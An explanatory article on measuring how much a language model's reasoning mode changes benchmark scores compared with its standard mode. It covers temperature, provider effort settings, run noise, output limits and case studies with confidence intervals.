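# Comparing a language model with and without reasoning: single runs, repeated runs and what the scores support

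## What are the two modes, and what does one run measure?

Many current large language models can answer a question either directly or after writing out lengthy intermediate reasoning. Developers and outside testers often give a model the same questions both ways and report both scores to show how much the reasoning helps. *Standard mode* here means that the model answers with reasoning switched off, or at the lowest setting the provider allows. *Reasoning mode* means that the same model writes reasoning before its answer, which vendors usually call "thinking" or "extended thinking".

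### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. The network gives each candidate token $i$ a number $z_i$, and the probability of drawing that token is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At $T=2$ they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the model takes the likeliest token every time.

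At ordinary temperatures, the same question can get a different answer on a second try. One different token early on is enough, because every later token depends on it. Lowering the temperature would remove most of this variation, but reasoning modes often don't allow it. Docker, whose agent software connects to Claude models, notes that Claude's developer, Anthropic, requires a temperature of 1.0 when extended thinking is on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave temperature out of their requests to those two models.

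Reasoning tokens come from this same sampling process. The model generates them before its final answer, then generates the answer as a continuation of the question and the reasoning. The models in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), which expose their whole output, put their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and their answer after the closing marker. To switch reasoning off, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning segment, so the model had to begin directly with the answer.

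Commercial providers mostly withhold the reasoning text. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens to developers but bills them as output, and says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of them. In a sample usage record from Anthropic, 312 of the 348 billed output tokens are reasoning.

A long chain of reasoning involves many random draws, so two chains from the same question can differ greatly. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), the researchers sent 30 questions to a Claude Sonnet model five times each at the "high" effort setting. On one question, the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the cost of a call ranged from $0.0006 to $0.39, a factor of about 600. They picked that question as an illustration after seeing the results, so it can't be used to estimate how common such variation is. Only three of the 30 questions had mixed outcomes at that setting.

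### The controls, 2024 to 2026

Before reasoning became a product feature, people got something like it by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. The first dedicated reasoning models were separate products. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) dates OpenAI's o1 to 12 September 2024, and Google launched an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, that December. To measure what reasoning added, a tester had to compare two models that might differ in other ways. The usual example is DeepSeek's R1, which reasons, and V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

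Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made a cleaner comparison possible. Users could turn extended thinking on or off, and Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that turning it on gives "the very same model" more time. Developers could also set a thinking budget, a maximum number of reasoning tokens. The price per token was the same in both modes, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, so reasoning mode cost more only because it produced more tokens.

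Google's Gemini 2.5 models, also from 2025, added what Google calls dynamic thinking. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that the model determines how long to think before answering, and that developers can also set a budget. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig*, the documentation of a third-party programming library, lists a budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 0 turns thinking off. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the range is 128 to 32,768, so developers can't turn thinking off.

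OpenAI instead uses a named effort level, such as low, medium or high, rather than a number of tokens. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium and did not support "none" (no reasoning), whereas GPT-5.1 supported "none" and made it the default. Testers who left the setting alone were therefore testing GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-5.1 without it.

By 2026 Anthropic had moved to effort levels too. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists token budgets as deprecated on Claude Opus 4.6 and as an error on Claude Opus 4.7. Adaptive reasoning replaced them. The model now determines for each request whether to reason and how much, with the effort level as soft guidance. Anthropic writes that Claude almost always thinks at "high" effort, may skip thinking on simple queries at "medium", and skips it on simple tasks at "low". So a benchmark score at medium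 effort can mix questions the model reasoned about with questions it answered without reasoning. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort in its coding tool also affects how many files the model reads and how much it verifies.

Several of the newest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models on which thinking is always on. Developers can still turn it off on Haiku 5.5 at effort levels up to high. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests that set reasoning to "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* gives "low" as the lowest level for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

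For models that always reason at least a little, "standard mode" means the lowest available level of reasoning, so comparing the two modes means comparing less reasoning with more. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) labels Gemini 3 Flash's "minimal" level "instant", but warns that the model still reasons a little there. Reasoning levels also differ across companies. Under settings that the study treated as light reasoning, the average number of reasoning tokens per call differed between model families by two orders of magnitude.

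### Benchmarks, runs and mean accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A *run* is one pass over the whole list, with one scored answer per question, though some papers use "run" for a single attempt at a single question. The score of a run is its accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that this is the same as pass@1, a label many result tables use.

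When testers make several runs, they usually report the *mean accuracy*. With $K$ runs, and $A_r$ the accuracy of run $r$,

$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}A_r .$$

This is also called avg@K. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), for instance, sets $K$ to 8 on every benchmark and cites the randomness of sampling as the reason.

To see what $A_r$ measures, it helps to give each question its own probability of a correct answer. Call it $p_i$ for question $i$. It is the share of correct answers the model would give if someone asked it that question a very large number of times under unchanged conditions: the same prompt, temperature, effort setting and limit on output. (It has nothing to do with how confident the answer sounds.) A run draws one outcome per question, right with probability $p_i$ and wrong otherwise. For a benchmark of $N$ questions, the *true score* is the average of these probabilities:

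$$\text{true score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i .$$

Switching modes can change every $p_i$, raising some and perhaps lowering others. Comparing the modes means estimating the difference between their true scores, which nobody observes directly.

Suppose a model answers the four questions on a benchmark correctly with probabilities 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Its true score is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0)/4, or 50%. In any run it gets the first question right and the fourth wrong, so the result depends on the middle two.

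| Question 2 ($p=0.7$) | Question 3 ($p=0.3$) | Score of the run | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 75% | 0.21 |
| right | wrong | 50% | 0.49 |
| wrong | right | 50% | 0.09 |
| wrong | wrong | 25% | 0.21 |

A single run gives the true score 58% of the time. The other 42% of the time it misses by 25 points, equally often too high and too low, even though the model hasn't changed. The expected score is therefore exactly the true score, 50%. The mean of ten runs has the same expected score but is less likely to miss by a large amount.

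Real benchmarks are longer, and lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel, so the swings are smaller. They do not vanish. *SoftwareGym* (2026) includes three runs of the model Seed 2.1 Pro on the same 244 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which a model operates desktop software. The scores were 72.59, 70.13 and 68.49, with a mean of 70.41. A reader who saw only the first run would put the model four points higher than a reader who saw only the third. Within the spreadsheet tasks alone, a much smaller set, the three scores ran from 87.23 down to 70.21. (OSWorld's scores are averages of a reward per task. The argument is the same, with the expected reward in place of $p_i$.)

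How much a score can swing depends on how many questions are like the middle two. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a real counterpart to the four-question example, in which a small coding agent attempted 128 programming tasks eight times each. The agent solved 10 tasks every time and 83 never, and only the other 35 had mixed results. Its totals were therefore stable, with 103 of 512 attempts (20.1%) successful in one session and 97 of 512 (18.9%) in another.

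Some of the 83 unsolved tasks may well have $p_i>0$, meaning the agent can occasionally solve them. A task with a 10% chance of success on each attempt still has a 43% chance of going unsolved in all eight, since $0.9^8\approx0.43$.

All of this variation is *run noise*, which occurs because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Scores also have *question noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. The four above are only some of the many that someone could have written, and the model would have had a different true score on another four. Repeating a run doesn't reduce question noise, because every run uses the same questions.

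People sample a model repeatedly for two purposes. A tester may repeat a run to estimate a score by averaging over all the answers. A developer may instead draw many answers to one question to get a better answer, for example by keeping the most common one, as Anthropic did in experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repetition of this second kind can raise the score itself.

### One average beside one run

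Some comparisons use the same number of attempts for both modes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles with and without extended thinking, used 25 samples per model for each puzzle. Other studies vary the number. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) set it separately for each model, with three repetitions for DeepSeek-R1.

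*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gave two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro different numbers of attempts at 100 research-level mathematics questions. The ordinary version had 20 attempts at each question, and 406 of its 2,000 attempts (20%) were correct. Deep Think, which reasons more heavily, had three attempts at each, and 141 of its 300 attempts (47%) were correct. Google offers no setting for Gemini 3.1 Pro below "low", so this compares more reasoning with less. Part of the gap arises because 58% of the ordinary version's attempts produced no answer, compared with 17% of Deep Think's.

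In its starkest form, the imbalance leaves the reasoning mode with a single run. The figures below are invented, for a benchmark of 200 questions:

| Mode | Runs | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5, averaged | 61.2% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 68.0% |

The standard score is based on 1,000 answers and the reasoning score on 200, though both are reported to the same decimal place. The gap between them is 6.8 points, which includes all the run noise from the single reasoning run because there are no other reasoning runs to average it out.

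## What else changes when reasoning is switched on?

The 6.8-point gap in that example measures the effect of reasoning only if nothing else differs between the two rows, and usually something does. The off setting may not turn reasoning off, and testers often have to change the prompt, the temperature or the output limit along with the mode. Averaging over more runs reduces run noise but doesn't remove these differences. For example, an output limit that cuts off long answers will do so in every run.

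The most basic thing that can change along with reasoning is the model itself. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether reasoning damages a conversational quality that the researchers call warm restraint. They switched reasoning on and off in 11 models. With reasoning on, none became significantly worse, three became significantly better, and the pooled effect (+0.17) could not be distinguished from zero. Large drops, of 1.9 to 2.7, appeared only when they compared reasoning models with separately trained chat models. Anyone who saw only those comparisons would have wrongly attributed a difference between models to reasoning.

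### Off, minimal and default

Testers who keep the model fixed still have to find its off switch. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used one fixed version of a model from each of five families, with these settings:

| Model | Standard mode | Reasoning mode | Mean reasoning tokens per call in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | thinking left out of the request | budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 |
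| GPT-5.5 | effort "none" | effort "medium" | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | level "minimal" | level "low" | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off | on | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | on | 2,639 |

Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at "minimal", and the amount of reasoning in the reasoning mode also varies between models. The study was meant to use light reasoning for every model, but GPT-5.5's setting changed from "none" to "medium". Claude could use up to 1,024 reasoning tokens but used 33 on average, which is a sentence or two. A standard mode that still reasons a little shrinks the gap between the two modes, as does a reasoning mode that hardly reasons.

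Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, needed several different settings to minimize reasoning in seven models judging Korean support dialogues. They set both GPT models to "none" and Claude Haiku 4.5 to "disabled". They set Claude Sonnet 5.5 to "between_tools", which allows reasoning only between uses of a tool and therefore prevents it in requests without tools. They ran two Gemini Flash-Lite models at "minimal", which, they note, "does not guarantee zero thinking tokens". Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, so they ran it at low effort and excluded it from their statistical tests.

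Leaving the setting out of the request is riskier still, because defaults differ even among one company's models. Yeabin Moon's *The Price of Thinking* lists the documented defaults of seven models as of 14 July 2026 and reports test requests sent two days later. When a request doesn't specify effort, the three GPT-5.6 models use medium, while Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 use high. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no effort setting. Claude also has a separate field for thinking. If a request omits that as well, Opus 4.8 doesn't reason, while Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 reason adaptively. Developers can't disable adaptive reasoning in Fable 5, and trying to do so returns an error.

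Defaults also change between versions. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request without the thinking field runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with adaptive reasoning on Opus 5. A tester who reuses an old standard-mode script that omits the field would therefore run Opus 5 with reasoning in both conditions, and the gap between them would almost disappear. Two such conditions were close in Moon's main experiment, where Sonnet 5 used reasoning tokens in 141 of 150 calls with effort explicitly set to high and in 140 of 150 with the setting left out.

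A positive reasoning token count can help identify some of these mistakes, because it proves that the model reasoned. A count of zero could mean either that reasoning was off or that an adaptive model used none on an easy question. In Moon's test requests, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both returned zero reasoning tokens, although the documentation describes reasoning as off for Opus 4.8 and adaptive for Sonnet 5.

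Sometimes the reasoning setting in a request has no effect. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) warns that Gemini 3 has replaced its numerical thinking budget with named levels. If a request contains only the old budget, the model runs at its default level without an error. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignored its own effort parameter on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, so earlier comparisons of low and high effort that used this parameter on those models ran both conditions at the same setting.

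Other models still reason when the setting is off. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, produced a reasoning section in all 1,000 outputs with its effort set to "none". The scoring program was written for outputs without reasoning, so it treated the reasoning and the answer as one text and could not read 95 of the answers to logic questions. The reasoning may have raised the standard score, while the unreadable answers lowered it.

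Turning reasoning off can also restrict the effort setting. According to Anthropic, thinking can be disabled in Claude Opus 5 only at "high" effort or below, and the two higher levels return an error. Comparing Opus 5 without reasoning to Opus 5 at maximum effort therefore changes two settings, and effort can affect more than the length of the reasoning.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

Even when the off switch works, it controls only the separate reasoning segment. The model can still work through the problem in its answer.

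In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model trained for both modes. Their tests included AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode. They also counted "reflective words" such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often accompany a change of course in written reasoning.

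| Model and mode | Correct | Tokens per answer | Reflective words in all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

In one standard-mode answer, Qwen3-8B left the reasoning segment empty, wrote a solution, broke off with "Wait — this is not correct", and carried on to a wrong result. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, another model used as a classifier found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of standard-mode outputs. Counting reflective words alone would have missed most of this reasoning. One batch of Qwen3-8B's AIME answers contained only 24 such words in total, but the classifier found reasoning in 98% of the answers.

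The AIME prompt in Wang and colleagues' paper includes an instruction to reason step by step, so some visible working was to be expected in either mode. The baseline's answers, at 1,729 tokens, also contain more than a final result. Leakage can't account for the whole difference between 24.0% and 6.7%, because the two models were also trained differently.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by much of the same team, reports a more extreme case. On AIME 2024, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 23% in standard mode and 68% in reasoning mode, even though its standard answers were about three quarters as long (12,506 tokens per answer, compared with 16,466). Length is therefore a poor measure of useful reasoning. The table also includes Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a separate release meant to work without a reasoning mode, which reasoned at length in its answers and scored 63%. A tester who used that release as the standard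 mode would report a gap of about 5 points instead of about 45.

Prompts can instead widen the gap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) turned reasoning off and also replaced an instruction to explain the thought process with one to give only the final answer. Its standard mode therefore lost both hidden and visible reasoning, which can make the gap larger than turning off hidden reasoning alone would.

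Prompting a model to write even one sentence of visible reasoning can change its results in standard mode. Han and Kim had six models judge dialogues with reasoning off or at its lowest level, either giving a verdict alone or first writing a one-sentence rationale. They measured agreement between models from different companies with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The rationale raised kappa from 0.71 to 0.78 with English instructions and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

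Whether leakage counts as a bias depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a mode for a product wants to test the standard mode as users would get it, including any reasoning it writes in its answers. But if the goal is to measure what reasoning contributes, leakage makes that contribution look too small.

### Temperature

Besides fixing the temperature, turning on thinking in older Claude models prevents testers from forcing the model to use a tool or writing the first words of its reply, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. Testers use both techniques to get answers in a fixed format. If they use them only in standard mode, reasoning mode may lose more answers to formatting errors. But starting the reply with "The answer is" also leaves the model little room to work through the problem in its reply, which can lower the standard-mode score.

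In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) left temperature unset for Claude models with thinking on because of the temperature restriction. For models without thinking, they generally used 0.6 for writing proofs and 0.01 for checking them, having found that 0.6 gave better proofs than lower values. A low temperature can therefore hurt performance, and using different temperatures with and without reasoning can widen or narrow the gap in scores.

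Temperature's effect on variation between runs is easier to predict. Suppose a tester runs the standard mode five times at temperature 0 and the reasoning mode once at 1.0. The five standard runs will differ little, so averaging them gains little, while the reasoning mode, whose sampling is more random, has only one run. Some variation can remain even at temperature 0, which Anthropic notes never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier Claude models.

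This difference no longer exists on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, because Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature whether reasoning is on or off. OpenRouter instead ignores the parameter on Opus 4.7, so a tester there may wrongly believe that a temperature of 0 took effect. The difference remains on some OpenAI models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when effort is "none", whereas reasoning models generally don't accept such settings.

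### Output limits

The output token limit usually covers both the reasoning and the answer. A limit that is more than enough for a direct answer can therefore be too small when reasoning is on, and the model may run out of tokens before it answers.

For example, Han and Kim set their smallest output limit in one condition because the models returned only a verdict. Claude Opus 5.5, the model whose reasoning they couldn't turn off, failed to deliver 394 of 1,152 verdicts (34%), even after a retry. All but one of these failures hit the limit. The other six models together lost 20 verdicts out of 76,032 in the whole study.

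The reported score then depends on what the tester does with missing answers. Take the invented reasoning run from before, with 136 of 200 answers correct, and suppose that 12 of the other 64 were cut off. Counting them as wrong gives 68.0%. Dropping them gives 136/188, or 72.3%, which is probably too high because long reasoning tends to go with hard questions. In general, if $R$ of $N$ answers are right and $C$ are cut off, then with the other answers unchanged

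$$\frac{R}{N}\le\text{score with room to finish}\le\frac{R+C}{N}.$$

Here the range is 68.0% to 74.0%, so the gap from the standard score of 61.2% could be 6.8 to 12.8 points, before accounting for noise between runs.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured the effect of limiting the length of a model's reasoning. When a model reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and took the answer option to which it gave the highest probability, which is more lenient than marking the answer wrong. On 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 reasoning tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 76.6% with 8,192 and 76.8% with no limit. Reasoning therefore raised its score by about 10 points under the tightest limit and about 26 points with no limit. Harder questions need more tokens. On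 GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 18.7% of the model's attempts were still unfinished at 8,192 tokens.

A tight limit on reasoning length can reverse a ranking. Carlon and colleagues let two gpt-oss models finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut off the high-effort reasoning on the same question at the same length. Answers from the finished reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the reasoning that was cut off. High effort could still reach a higher final accuracy when allowed to finish.

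Models with the same total token limit can still be tested under different conditions. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) gave most models a single limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, but gave Claude Opus and Sonnet 16,384 tokens for reasoning and another 16,384 for the answer. With a shared limit, long reasoning can leave no room for the answer. Separate limits prevented this for the Claude models, but left them less room for reasoning than the other models could use.

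Output limits can also differ between answers that count toward the same score. Arkoudas and Batzoglou sent most of their Claude requests in batches, with a limit of 64,000 output tokens for Opus 4.5, then filled in missing answers with individual requests, with a limit of 21,333. They also reran malformed answers and failed calls, typically at least three times for the models that had trouble, and dropped a question from the total if no response ever came. They counted incomplete responses as answers. Such rules can favor reasoning mode. If long reasoning causes more failures, it also leads to more retries, while a standard answer that is complete but wrong gets none.

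### Tools and time

When a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, reasoning can change what it does as well as how long it deliberates. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort could change a model's whole strategy, often by making it check its own work. Higher effort often raised overall success, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. The score difference between reasoning settings in such a test includes the effect of the extra actions, and it will depend on how many steps and which tools the tester allows. The researchers want providers to specify what each effort level controls.

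Anthropic warns that Opus 5 with thinking disabled occasionally writes a tool request as ordinary text. If the testing software doesn't recognize the request, the tool never runs and the task may fail. These failures widen the gap between scores with and without reasoning, for a reason that has little to do with how difficult the task is.

Time limits mostly hurt the slower mode. Moon recorded a median time of 17.8 seconds and a maximum of 483 seconds in a sample of 20 calls to Claude Fable 5. A two-minute limit would have cut off the slowest call without affecting the typical one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou set a limit of 30 minutes.

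### A clean comparison

*JaleesBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants make good spiritual company, avoids most of these problems in one comparison. It reran three models on 140 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure, with thinking on and the models served exactly as before. The scores moved by 0.05 or less. A null result could also mean that the switch had done nothing, so it helps that one of the models, Gemma 4, failed a classic reasoning trap with thinking off and passed it with thinking on.

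A tester can aim for the conditions on the left of this table and record the details on the right where they can't be met:

| Keep the same in both modes | Otherwise record |
|---|---|
| Model version and the service that runs it | the model name returned with each answer, and the date |
| Prompt, including any request to show working | both prompts, and the length of the visible answers |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | the value in each mode, or that the provider fixes it |
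| An output limit that almost no answer reaches | each limit, and how many answers hit it |
| Tools, time limit and retries | what each mode had, and how many retries it used |
| Treatment of missing answers | the score with them counted as wrong and with them dropped |

Only the reasoning setting should differ between the two conditions. Every request should set it explicitly, and the log should include the number of reasoning tokens for each question. Testing software can also log the settings that a provider refuses. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* records in its result file every setting that its program had to drop.

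The order of calls matters too, because a service can change or slow down during a test. Moon always queued the high-effort call before its counterpart, and concedes that the design can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of going first. Alternating or randomizing the order would have solved this.

Moon also labels every call with one of five outcomes: correct, wrong, no answer because the output limit ran out, no answer for another reason, or a failure on the provider's side. With the counts for each mode, a reader can recompute the score gap under any rule for scoring missing answers.

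## How large is the gap between the modes?

The smaller the gap, the more precisely a tester has to measure it. One run per mode on a few hundred questions is enough to detect a 20-point gain, but a 2-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. Results published in 2026 ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of nearly 25, and some of the largest losses were probably due more to output limits than to the quality of the reasoning.

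### Astronomical alerts

The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the northern sky, sends out an alert when it detects something that may be new or changing. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,500 of these alerts, 300 from each of five classes: supernovae, variable stars, active galactic nuclei (the bright centers of some galaxies), asteroids, and "bogus" alerts caused by the instrument or the image processing. Each alert came with three small images and a list of measurements, and each model classified it once per mode.

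| Model | Standard | Reasoning | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 44.3% | +9.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | +7.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 26.7% | +1.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3% | 8.4% | −13.9 | 1.3 |

Chen and colleagues calculated each standard error from the two accuracies, $p_S$ and $p_R$, and the number of alerts, $N$:

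$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{N}+\frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{N}}$$

For Claude Opus 4.7, the 95% confidence interval for the 11.7-point gain is 8.2 to 15.3 points (1.96 standard errors on either side), so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error formula assumes that the two modes answered separate samples of alerts, but they answered the same ones. Some alerts are hard in both modes, and a paired comparison would probably give a smaller standard error because that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference.

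Nearly all of Claude's gain came from asteroids. It recognized 3.3% of them in standard mode and 57.3% in reasoning mode. Asteroids make up a fifth of the alerts, so this improvement accounts for 10.8 points of its 11.7-point overall gain. Qwen3.5-397B also improved on asteroids, from 17.0% to 80.7%, but it fell from 56.7% to 18.0% on supernovae. Someone looking for supernovae would do much worse with its reasoning mode, despite its 9.3-point overall gain. The overall gap depends on the mix of alerts. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of each class, but the real stream is very uneven.

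The 20,000-token output limit in reasoning mode makes the results for the two smaller models hard to interpret. Qwen3.5-4B used 16,623 tokens per alert on average, and Chen and colleagues mark its loss as a case of truncation. They describe Qwen3.5-35B's two modes as essentially tied, but it probably reached the limit too. The standard errors they give for the first step of its classification imply that only about 970 of its 1,500 reasoning answers were readable, compared with nearly all of its standard answers. The unreadable ones counted as wrong. By the bounds in the previous section, its reasoning score under a high enough limit could have been between 27% and about 62%, so the tie may hide a substantial gain from reasoning.

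This also weakens the paper's conclusion that the benefit of reasoning grows with model capacity. Without the two smaller models, the conclusion rests on three gains between 7.4 and 11.7 points. The largest and smallest differ by 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so chance could explain the difference.

The amount of extra text doesn't explain the gains either. Claude gained the most while writing only 154 more tokens per alert in reasoning mode (806, up from 652 in standard mode). GPT-5.4 wrote about 2,100 more and gained less. The prompt in both modes asked for evidence and an interpretation before the classification, so standard mode already included some visible reasoning.

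### Commonsense questions

Gains are smaller on *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 questions that are easy for people but contain a trap. One question is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

The paper describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model, which implies three runs. With 300 answers per mode, GPT-5.4's gain is ten answers (3.3 points) and Claude's is nine (3 points). The answers are not independent, because each question contributes three of them. Even if they were, the unpaired 95% interval would extend about 7 points on either side of each gain.

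Tang also translated the questions into Chinese and tested the same models again. This time both scored lower with reasoning. GPT-5.4 fell from 70.7% to 65.7%, and Claude fell from 83.3% to 80.0%. Reasoning might work less well in Chinese, but a 3-point gap that changes sign when the same questions are translated would also be expected if the true effect were close to zero.

The swings within categories are much larger. BrainBench has 20 categories of five questions each, so each category score is based on 15 answers per mode:

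| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic or social intent | +26.7 (4 answers) | +33.3 (5 answers) |
| Semantic scope trick | +13.3 (2 answers) | −20.0 (3 answers) |
| Naive physics error | −26.7 (4 answers) | 0 |
| Negation and exception logic | −13.3 (2 answers) | 0 |

Each category has only five questions, so if a model gets one question wrong in all three standard runs and right in all three reasoning runs, its category score rises by 20 points. Claude's 20-point loss on semantic scope could come from a single question. Tang attributes such losses to "overthinking", in which the model's first intuition is right and further deliberation leads it to a wrong answer. That may happen, but five questions are too few to establish that it happens more in one category than another. The gains on social intent are somewhat more convincing because both models improved, though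 they answered the same five questions.

### A difference of one subtask

Small samples can also hide a real effect. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a report on a small cybersecurity model, also tested two much larger models with reasoning on and off. The models had one attempt at each of 171 guided subtasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with at most five steps per attempt. The output limit was 65,536 tokens with reasoning on, about twice the limit with it off.

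The model alias3-max solved 97 subtasks with reasoning on and 96 with it off. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 in both modes. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that reasoning doesn't significantly change the result, but omits "significantly" elsewhere in the report, and uses this finding to justify comparing all the report's models with reasoning off.

The first difference is 0.6 percentage points. Applying the formula from the astronomy study gives a standard error of 5.4 points:

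$$\sqrt{\frac{0.567\times0.433}{171}+\frac{0.561\times0.439}{171}}\approx0.054$$

The 95% interval is therefore 0.6 plus or minus 10.5, or roughly −10 to +11 points. These data are consistent with a true gain as large as the one GPT-5.4 made on astronomical alerts, or a loss of the same size. They rule out a 20-point effect, but they don't show that reasoning makes no difference.

The subtasks belong to the same 40 challenges, so the 171 results are less informative than 171 unrelated ones. But both conditions used the same subtasks, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval considerably. That would require knowing how many subtasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, and the report gives only the subtask totals. It also gives the number of challenges each model solved completely, which for alias3-max was 17 with reasoning and 13 without, a difference of 10 percentage points.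 With only 40 challenges, this is no more conclusive than the difference of one subtask, but it is a reason not to read that smaller difference as evidence of no effect.

### Cases where reasoning lowers the score

Reasoning can also lower scores by more than chance would explain. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested models on simple operations with letters, such as counting the characters in a word. One task was to decide whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. Qwen3.6-27B judged 800 strings in each mode, at temperature 0, after seeing zero, one or four worked examples:

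| Examples in the prompt | Standard | Reasoning | Gap, with unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 ± 2.4 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 ± 3.4 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 ± 2.7 |

(The intervals come from the same formula as before, applied to the published accuracies.)

Reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples and hurt when it included them, and none of the three intervals includes zero. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have reached a confident conclusion that the results from another prompt contradict, and repeating the runs with the same prompt would not have revealed the conflict.

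For the prompt with four examples, Larni and colleagues also compared the modes item by item. Their odds ratio of 27.5, together with the size of the drop, implies that the model got 55 items right only in standard mode and 2 right only in reasoning mode. Because this split is so uneven, the interval for the drop is narrower, at about 6.6 ± 1.8 points. Almost all of the drop came from palindromes that the model rejected. It recognized 90.8% of them in standard mode and 77.3% in reasoning mode, and it made almost no mistakes on the other strings in either mode. All the answers were readable, so formatting errors can't explain the drop.

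Gemma4-31B scored nearly the same in both modes on four of the tasks. Its scores were already close to 100%, so reasoning could raise them only slightly. Larni and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1-32B as a model that benefits from reasoning. But its "non-thinking" setting turned off only the recording of the reasoning, so the model reasoned in both settings and comparing them can't measure the effect of reasoning.

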